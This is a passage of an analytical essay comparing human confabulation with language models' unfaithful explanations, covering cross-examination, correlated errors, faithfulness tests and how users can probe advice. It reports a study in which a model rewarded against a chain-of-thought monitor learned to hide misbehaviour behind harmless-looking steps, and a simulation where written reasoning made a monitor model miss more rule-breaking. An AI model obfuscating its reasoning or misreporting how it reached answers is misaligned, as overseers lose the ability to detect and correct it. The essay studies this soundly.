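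The philosopher Victoria McGeer has argued that in much of our talk about our own minds, saying what we believe or why we acted also commits us to it, and we adjust our behaviour to fit. Brandom also treats claims as commitments, but McGeer is more interested in how people come to live up to them. Uwe Peters used her idea against the parity argument in 2023. He argued that human decisions can be more transparent than an algorithm's, even if people often misreport their causes, because people who give reasons frequently regulate themselves to make the reports true. He thinks that systems which explain an algorithm's decisions don't regulate themselves in this way and may mislead users who expect them to.

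The reasons people make up can change what they think. In a 2018 experiment, Thomas Strandberg and colleagues asked people about political issues and secretly reversed some of their answers, as in earlier studies of choice blindness. Participants corrected only about half of the changes. A week later, their opinions were still closer to the false answers, and the shift was considerably larger among those who had been asked to argue for those answers.

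A confabulated reason can therefore help others predict what a person will do, but she can also end up holding an opinion because somebody tricked her into defending it. Neither effect supports her account of why she made the original choice.

A language model shows something similar within one conversation, because what it has already written affects what it writes next. GPT-4's hasty answer about 9677 led it to give false factors, but did not affect what it said about 13 in a separate conversation.

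Companies can narrow this gap by letting a model keep notes between conversations, or by training it to apply a stated rule consistently. The difference is therefore one of degree, but it still matters in ordinary use. If a model tells one tenant that a missing clause is decisive, that statement will not make it treat the next tenant's missing clause the same way, so any consistency has to come from its training.

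### Questioning, and answering for mistakes

Barez and colleagues also say that people in important roles can be cross-examined, with documents and professional licences as independent evidence. A good barrister compares what a witness says with her emails rather than relying on her insight into her own mind.

People can check a model's claims against documents, as they can with a witness's. They can also ask the model the same question again with one detail changed, when it has no memory of the first time, which is impossible with a witness. In principle, this makes a model easier to question than a person.

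Barez and colleagues complain that people often don't bother to check a model's stated reasoning. They used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent research papers that involve chains of thought, and estimate that 21.7% build a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the written steps are faithful. For medical papers the figure was 14 out of 35. The classification was rough, and people who checked a sample disagreed with some of the labels, mostly because GPT-4o had found claims about interpretability in papers that made none. Even so, the result suggests that some researchers trust a model's account more than a court would trust a witness's.

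Cross-examination also assumes that the witness hasn't been trained to look innocent. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Baker and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded a model for written steps in which a monitor found no sign of misbehaviour. The model learned to write harmless-looking steps while continuing to misbehave. People also learn to hide their thoughts, as a child does when parents punish every confession, but most people don't spend years being rewarded for saying something other than what they think. Whether a model has been rewarded for this depends on its developer's training methods, which users generally can't see.

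Doctors and language models differ more clearly in responsibility. A doctor can lose her licence for giving a careless reason, so she has a motive to check. A language model faces no such penalty. Somebody else has to answer for its mistakes, such as the company that built it or the clinic that used it, and they may have had little part in the decision. For now, this looks like a difference in kind. It can be managed by requiring a particular person to sign off on the model's advice, but then the trust rests partly on her, and she needs something she can check before she signs.

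### Knowing what mistakes to expect

We trust people partly because we know how they go wrong. They make mistakes when tired, lose their place in long sums and favour their friends. Since we share their psychology, we can often guess where to look for errors.

This helps less with models. In the Apple experiments, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with ten disks, but went wrong by about the fourth move of a River Crossing puzzle with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Few people would have predicted this. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that River Crossing puzzles of that size are rarer on the web, so the model may have seen fewer of them. Knowing what was in its training text would help predict its mistakes, but developers seldom disclose this.

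The pattern of mistakes also changes from one model to the next. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little difficulty with River Crossing puzzles that used a two-person boat, as the three-pair puzzle did. Somebody who works with one model for a year can learn its habits as she would a colleague's, but some of that knowledge will be out of date when the company replaces the model. So this is a difference of degree, and it doesn't disappear just because the new model makes fewer mistakes, since rarer mistakes can be harder to anticipate.

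### The same mistake in many places

A doctor with a mistaken belief about a drug will pass it on to her own patients, but a language model that has learned the same mistake can pass it on to everyone who asks.

Relying on the same model also makes a second opinion less useful. Suppose two doctors each misjudge 1% of cases, independently of each other. A patient who sees both will get two wrong opinions once in 10,000 cases. If both doctors rely on the same model and it misjudges 1% of cases, both opinions will be wrong once in 100 cases, so the second adds nothing.

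Using a different company's model is only a limited help, because models often make the same mistakes. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models made highly similar errors even when different companies had built them.

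People's mistakes aren't independent either. Most of the shoppers who compared identical stockings leaned the same way, so asking a second shopper would have given the same bad advice. Models' answers vary from run to run, which is why voting worked for Meyerson and colleagues. Voting removes slips that occur in only some runs, but it can't remove a misconception that every run shares. But a developer who finds such a misconception may be able to correct it in every copy of the model, while nobody can quickly retrain all the world's doctors.

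### Why other people should check the argument

Mercier and Sperber's view that reasoning works best in discussion changes what the evidence about confabulation means. In *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), they argue that reasoning evolved mainly to help us justify ourselves to other people, persuade them, and judge their reasons. On this view, people don't need to be strict about their own reasons, because others will look for flaws in them.

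If that is right, people should reason much better in discussion than alone. In a well-known puzzle, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to check whether every card with a vowel has an even number on the back. Most choose E and 4, or just E. The correct answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule and nothing behind the 4 could.

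In 1998 David Moshman and Molly Geil gave students a version of this puzzle. Only 9% of those who worked alone got it right, compared with about 75% of groups of five or six. The discussion itself must have helped, presumably because people noticed what was wrong with each other's arguments. If each student had a 9% chance of knowing the answer, only about 43% of groups of six would include someone who knew it, so the groups can't simply have adopted that member's answer.

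Discussion doesn't always help this much. A group whose members already agree may only grow more confident, and many questions have no argument as decisive as the one that solves the four-card problem. The claim about evolution is also hard to test, but the evidence from the groups doesn't depend on it, and neither does the finding that people spot flaws in their own arguments when they think a stranger wrote them.

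In important matters, we seldom trust people's unaided judgement of their own reasons. Judges publish their reasons so that a higher court can overturn them, and scientists send their papers to reviewers who look for mistakes. If individuals are poor judges of their own arguments, these checks matter more, and they work only if there is an argument to inspect. People who use the second line of the parity argument point out that we trust people who can't explain themselves accurately, and infer that we should ask less of models. But treating models like people would mean asking them, too, for an argument that others can inspect.

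This supports checkable arguments, but not faithful explanations. A group could check Cora's derivation as well as Ann's. Finding out whether the model favours some tenants over others is a separate task, and an argument that persuades the whole group may make it harder.

It is also unclear how far models can take the place of the other people. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had two copies of Gemini work on the Tower of Hanoi together, taking turns to propose the next moves. The pair did worse than a single model working in stages, and began to struggle with only four disks. In most attempts they made only legal moves but went back and forth without finishing. The copies were meant to cooperate, so the experiment doesn't test whether one would have caught a flaw in the other's argument. But it shows that adding a second participant isn't enough, particularly one so similar to the first.

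### Levelling down

Another way to treat people and models equally is to trust people less. Evidence that people confabulate doesn't make language models more trustworthy. For example, a company that learns its interviewers often don't know why they prefer a candidate has a reason to change its interviews, but no reason to buy a program with the same fault.

This *levelling reply* is logically hard to reject, since the parity argument requires only equal treatment, at whatever level. People have also acted on it for a long time. Medical researchers don't tell doctors or patients who is getting the real drug, because neither group can be relied on to ignore that information. Some orchestras audition players behind a screen so that the judges can't see them.

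But we can't adopt a general policy of distrust. People reported fairly accurately what had mattered to them in choosing between homes, so the evidence doesn't count equally against every human report. And anyone who checks a person's or a model's reasoning eventually relies on somebody's judgement. It makes sense to lower our trust only where the experiments apply, as they do to first impressions.

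Levelling down also doesn't tell us whether to rely on people or models. Suppose a hospital tests its nurses and a model on the same patients, and finds that the nurses miss six emergencies in a hundred while the model misses three. Neither can give a trustworthy account of how it decides. If the hospital rejects the model for that reason alone and keeps relying on the nurses, it will miss three more emergencies in every hundred than it would with the model. In this case, Zerilli and colleagues' complaint about a double standard is justified. If the nurses and the model miss different patients, the hospital should probably use both and have a doctor see anyone that either of them flags.

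## How to judge an explanation a model gives

When the hospital's model flags a patient, it will usually give reasons, and a doctor has to decide what to make of them. She could be asking any of these questions:

- Is the argument sound as it stands, whoever or whatever wrote it?
- Does it report what produced the model's answer?
- Does it help her decide whether to accept the answer?

An explanation can do well on one of these and badly on the others. Cora's derivation about 391 is a sound argument, but it misreports how she got her answer. Dan's page accurately reports a bad argument. A complete record of the hidden computation would be accurate, but a doctor with only ten minutes to read it couldn't use it.

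### Plausible and faithful explanations

In 2020 the computer scientists Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg complained that researchers were conflating two properties of explanations. They called an explanation *plausible* if people find it convincing, even if it isn't *faithful*, meaning that it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer. Others had made a similar distinction before, but Jacovi and Goldberg's paper did much to make these the standard terms.

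Jacovi and Goldberg objected that researchers often tested explanations by asking people to rate them or by comparing them with the reasons people would give. Neither method can measure faithfulness, because people don't know how the system reached its output. If a model reached its answer by a strange route and described that route accurately, raters would probably mark the explanation down. Jacovi and Goldberg thought a plausible but unfaithful explanation might be the worst kind. Their example was a judge who asks a program whether a defendant will reoffend and mistakes its explanation for the real basis of its prediction. They also wanted researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness, because every explanation simplifies.

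Plausibility isn't soundness either. It depends on the reader, and mathematicians found Kempe's proof convincing for eleven years.

### A proof and a diagnosis

Suppose somebody asks a model whether *n*² − *n* is even for every whole number *n*. The model answers yes only because the question resembles many exercises with that answer, and then writes this proof:

- *n*² − *n* equals *n* × (*n* − 1).
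- *n* and *n* − 1 are neighbouring whole numbers, so one of them is even.
- A product with an even factor is even.

Learning more about the model that wrote a proof cannot make the proof worse. The premises guarantee the conclusion, so no omitted fact can overturn it. To find out whether the statement is true, a reader only has to check whether the argument is sound.

Suppose a model looks at a patient's notes and chest X-ray and diagnoses pneumonia. It cites a fever, a cough, a raised white cell count and a shadow on the lung. The patient has all four, and doctors recognise them as signs of pneumonia. But the deciding factor was a mark in the corner of the image, showing that the X-ray came from a portable machine. Hospitals use these machines for patients who are too ill to leave their beds, so in the model's training data the mark often went with pneumonia.

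Something like this has happened with simpler systems. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues found that networks trained to spot pneumonia on X-rays often did worse on images from hospitals they hadn't been trained on. They also found that a network could tell almost perfectly which hospital system an image came from.

The four signs don't guarantee pneumonia the way the premises of the proof guarantee its conclusion. A clot in the lung can cause much the same signs, so the diagnosis depends on how the model weighed the evidence, including evidence it didn't mention. A doctor learns nothing about that weighing by confirming the four signs. If the diagnosis depended on the mark, the model may give the same diagnosis to a bedridden patient with a clot, and it may miss pneumonia in someone who walks into a clinic.

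Barez and colleagues discuss an opposing view, that an explanation can be useful even if the model didn't reach its answer that way. A model might get a diagnosis right by copying it from similar cases in its training data, then justify it with textbook medicine, and those reasons would still help a doctor check it. They reply that doctors may come to trust such a model too much, and that its explanations could hide a systematic error.

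I think it depends on who is using the explanation and for what.

Suppose a model diagnoses X-rays from a mark in the corner of the image but gives textbook reasons for its diagnoses. A doctor who examines the patient herself can treat those reasons as a colleague's suggestions and check them. But a hospital that wants the model to read X-rays overnight, with nobody checking, needs to know that the model relies on the mark.

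### Grading the steps

To find out whether an argument is sound, an evaluator can grade its steps. *Measuring AI Reasoning* defines a valid chain as one in which each step is correct under the rules of its subject, and the steps agree with each other and with the conclusion. In practice the evaluator would do something like this:

1. Divide the explanation into steps that each make one claim.
2. Check each step mechanically where possible. A program can redo arithmetic, Lean can check a formal proof, and if the model claims to have searched a database, somebody can run the search again.
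3. Where no program can check a step, have a person or another model judge it against written criteria, and treat the result as weaker evidence.
4. Look for steps that contradict each other or the conclusion.

The guide then proposes two scores, the *step validity rate*, which is the average share of correct steps per solution, and the *verified solution rate*, which is the share of solutions in which every step is correct. Suppose a model writes a ten-step solution with one mistake and a four-step solution with none. Its step validity rate is 95%, the average of 90% and 100%, but its verified solution rate is 50%. The gap can be much wider in long solutions, where one wrong step in a hundred leaves the step validity rate at 99% but may still make the answer wrong.

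The guide also describes three levels of evidence researchers offer when they claim a model reasons. At the lowest level, they report only final answers. At the middle level, they also publish the written steps but don't test them, which the guide still counts as weak evidence. At the highest level, they have checked the steps. A company that releases a long chain of thought without any checks has therefore reached only the middle level.

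A perfect grade doesn't show where the answer came from. Cora would get full marks, and so would the explanation that cites four true signs of pneumonia. The guide therefore recommends also testing whether the steps influenced the answer.

### Changing the case and watching the answer

An evaluator who wants to know what produced an answer can change one detail of the case and see whether the answer changes. For the X-ray she could proceed as follows:

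1. Write down what the explanation implies, which here is that the fever matters and the type of machine doesn't.
2. Make copies of the case that each differ from the original in one detail. One copy lacks the mark in the corner, and another gives the patient a normal temperature.
3. Run every version many times, since a model's answers vary.
4. Compare how often the model diagnoses pneumonia.

Suppose it does so in 80 of 100 runs on the original, 45 without the mark, and 78 with a normal temperature. The mark clearly matters, although the explanation left it out. The difference between 80 and 78 could easily be chance, so the test gives no evidence that the fever mattered.

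This method doesn't require access to the hidden computation, and it also works on people. In 2004 the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported an experiment in which they answered job advertisements with made-up résumés, giving some applicants typically white names and others typically Black ones. Résumés with white names got about 50% more calls from employers, a difference the researchers could measure without asking any employer for an explanation.

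Evaluators can also change the written steps without changing the case. *Measuring AI Reasoning* proposes an *intervention faithfulness rate*, the share of such changes that affect the answer as expected. If an evaluator alters five steps that ought to matter, and four of the changes affect the answer as expected, the rate for that problem is 80%. This requires being able to edit the model's own chain of thought, and the results can mislead evaluators in the same ways as those of Lanham and colleagues.

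The main weakness of all these tests is that an evaluator finds only the causes she thinks of varying, so she will miss the effect of the mark in the corner if she doesn't suspect it. Barez and colleagues make a similar point about the hint experiments. Even a model that always mentions the hints may omit other causes, and its other steps may play no part in the answer. The results are also averages over many runs, so they can't establish what led to the particular diagnosis the doctor is considering.

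Testing every explanation this way would take a lot of resources. Barez and colleagues suggest training a second model to recognise explanations whose steps didn't contribute to the answer. Each training example would pair a chain of thought that the first model had actually used with one that only looked plausible. Nobody yet knows whether the second model would learn anything meaningful or just pick up quirks of wording in the examples.

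### Predicting the model's next answer

If an explanation correctly reports why a model gave an answer, readers should be able to use it to predict the model's answers in similar cases. In 2023, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested whether models' explanations meet this standard. Suppose a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader who believes this explanation will expect the model to say that penguins can fly too. Chen's team produced many altered questions of this kind, worked out which answers a reader would expect from the explanation, and compared them with the model's actual answers.

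The explanations often led to wrong expectations, even with GPT-4, then among the strongest models. More plausible explanations did not lead to more accurate expectations. Those models are obsolete, and researchers have since tried to fix the problem through training. In 2026 Peter Hase and Christopher Potts published *counterfactual simulation training*, a method that uses this sort of prediction to make chains of thought more faithful. Barez and colleagues count it among several training methods that have had partial success.

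A prediction test needs a control group that sees the question and the answer but not the explanation. A doctor can often guess what a model will say about an altered case because she knows medicine, much as the observers in Nisbett and Bellows's study could guess what had influenced the readers of the job application. If readers predict 85% of the model's answers with the explanation and 80% without it, the explanation has added only five percentage points. Researchers also have to note how many altered cases an explanation covers, because one as vague as "I considered all the findings together" yields no predictions and so can't lead to a wrong one.

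Good predictions don't prove that an explanation is true. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a false account of how it added 36 and 59, but anyone who believed that it carried the 1 would expect correct sums, and would usually get them. To expose a false account, the evaluator has to pick cases where the account and the suspected real cause lead to different predictions. For the X-ray model, those cases are patients who have all four signs but were imaged on an ordinary machine.

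### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

In 2023 Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld tried to make sense of many conflicting studies of people making decisions with AI advice. They proposed that explaining how a system reached its answer helps only to the extent that it lets the person verify that answer. They found that explanations often don't make verification possible, and argued that for most tasks no explanation could make it easy.

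If a program claims that a maze has a way out and draws the route, anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. If a program predicts that a defendant will reoffend and cites his age and previous convictions, the judge can confirm both facts and be no closer to knowing whether the prediction is right.

Explanations can do harm. Sunnie Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that people relied more on a language model's answer when it came with an explanation, whether the answer was right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contained visible inconsistencies.

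The layout of the steps also seems to matter. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, had GPT-5 answer questions in arithmetic, general knowledge and logic in six formats. One was a direct answer, and the other five set out steps in different ways. They kept only questions that the model had answered correctly in all six formats, then inserted a single mistake into some of the explanations. Fifty people, whom they recruited in university classes, looked for the mistakes and later chose the format they liked best. These are the results for the five formats with steps:

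| Format | Chose it as their favourite | Saw a mistake in correct steps | Located the inserted mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Several attempts, with the majority's steps shown | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| A plan, then the solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| A general template, then its application | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

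The most popular format, a plan followed by the solution, was among the worst for finding mistakes. But people said they would rely most on plain steps, so their trust wasn't entirely misplaced. When asked which format made mistakes easiest to locate, they most often picked the series of smaller problems. That format came second for locating mistakes, but it caused the most false alarms.

The samples are small, and each participant searched for mistakes in explanations of just one problem. The false alarm rates of 7.7% and 20.8% are 2 in 26 and 5 in 24, so the difference may be only three answers. The difference between locating 95.5% and 57.1% of the mistakes is harder to attribute to chance. But only the last two formats in the table had mistakes inserted into the general knowledge questions, so the comparison wasn't perfectly even. Lim and colleagues also used only one model and planted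 clear-cut errors, such as a wrong calculation. Real mistakes may be harder to see.

Participants also often disagreed about which step led most directly to the answer, which helps explain why checking is hard. A doctor with time to check only one or two steps may pick the wrong ones.

Written reasoning can also mislead a model that reviews another model's work. In a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of the cases in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules when given only a log of actions, and 51% when also given the full written reasoning. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports these figures, which apparently come from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), and adds that OpenAI disclosed neither the number of cases nor a reason for the decline in detection. The two models belong to the same family and may share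 blind spots.

The reasoning is still worth reading. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) says that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. A cautious reviewer could judge the actions before reading the reasons, so that a persuasive reason is less likely to influence her view of what the model did.

### How researchers rely on the written steps

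The survey by Barez and colleagues gives some idea of how often researchers treat written steps as a true account without testing them. They collected the 1,000 most recent papers, up to June 2025, that were at least eight pages long and mentioned chains of thought in their abstracts. GPT-4o read excerpts from each paper, including the abstract, the conclusion and passages about interpretability or transparency, and assigned the paper to one of five levels:

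- The paper makes no claim that the chain of thought explains the model.
- It makes such a claim only in passing.
- It presents the chain to people as an explanation, but nothing else in the paper depends on this.
- Its method depends on the chain being a true account, for example because the researchers diagnose the model's errors by reading it.
- An argument about safety or readiness for use depends on the chain being a true account.

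GPT-4o had to choose each paper's level by considering which of the paper's claims would fail if chains of thought were proved not to reflect a model's computation. It put 18.6% of the papers in the fourth level and 3.1% in the fifth, for the total of 21.7% mentioned earlier. Another 15.2% presented the chain as an explanation without depending on it. The share in the top two levels didn't fall over the period. It was higher for medicine and for autonomous robots (14 of 37 papers).

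The 21.7% may well be too high. A person labelled 100 of the papers without seeing GPT-4o's labels, and disagreed with GPT-4o on ten papers it had put in the top two levels. If those 100 papers were typical, GPT-4o had put about 22 of them in those levels, so nearly half of its labels there may have been wrong. The true share would then be closer to 12%, unless GPT-4o also rated some papers too low. The survey ends in mid-2025, so we can't tell from it whether practice has changed since.

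Barez and colleagues say researchers and users shouldn't treat a chain of thought as a sufficient explanation without further verification, and should rigorously test whether it is faithful when decisions depend on that. They also say anyone who claims that a chain of thought explains a model should publish the test results with the claim. Barez and colleagues would still use chains of thought to communicate with people and to monitor models.

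They leave open which tests to require for which uses, but the proof and the diagnosis suggest a partial answer. If a program offers arguments that an expert will check before anyone acts on them, its developers should mainly have to show that the steps are sound and easy to check. If engineers read the chain of thought to find out why a car didn't brake, they need evidence that changing its steps changes what the car does.

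### What a user can inspect

Few users could run all these tests, because the major providers keep the raw chain of thought private and show a summary, often written by another model. If the summary doesn't mention the mark on the X-ray, a doctor can't tell whether the chain of thought mentioned it. A summary may also turn a muddled step into a clear one, so the chain of thought may contain mistakes even if the summary has none. Users of openly released models such as DeepSeek's R1 can read the whole chain of thought.

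Privileged access also has limits. OpenAI gave the AI Security Institute its models' full written reasoning, but Exame reports that the company temporarily asked the institute to process it only with OpenAI's own models. The institute said the restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. OpenAI's researchers also expect written reasoning to become less reliable as a guide as models improve. According to Инк, they want people to examine models' actions, results and internal processes too.

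Ordinary users can still vary their questions. The tenant can start a new conversation and describe the same dispute without hinting that she wants to settle. In another, she can write as if she were the landlord. She should ask each version several times.

If the model advises both sides to settle, her wishes probably aren't determining its advice. If it recommends whatever the person asking seems to want, she has learned something that a summary of its reasoning probably wouldn't have included. Either way, she still doesn't know whether she would win in court. To find out, she needs an argument that someone who knows housing law can check.
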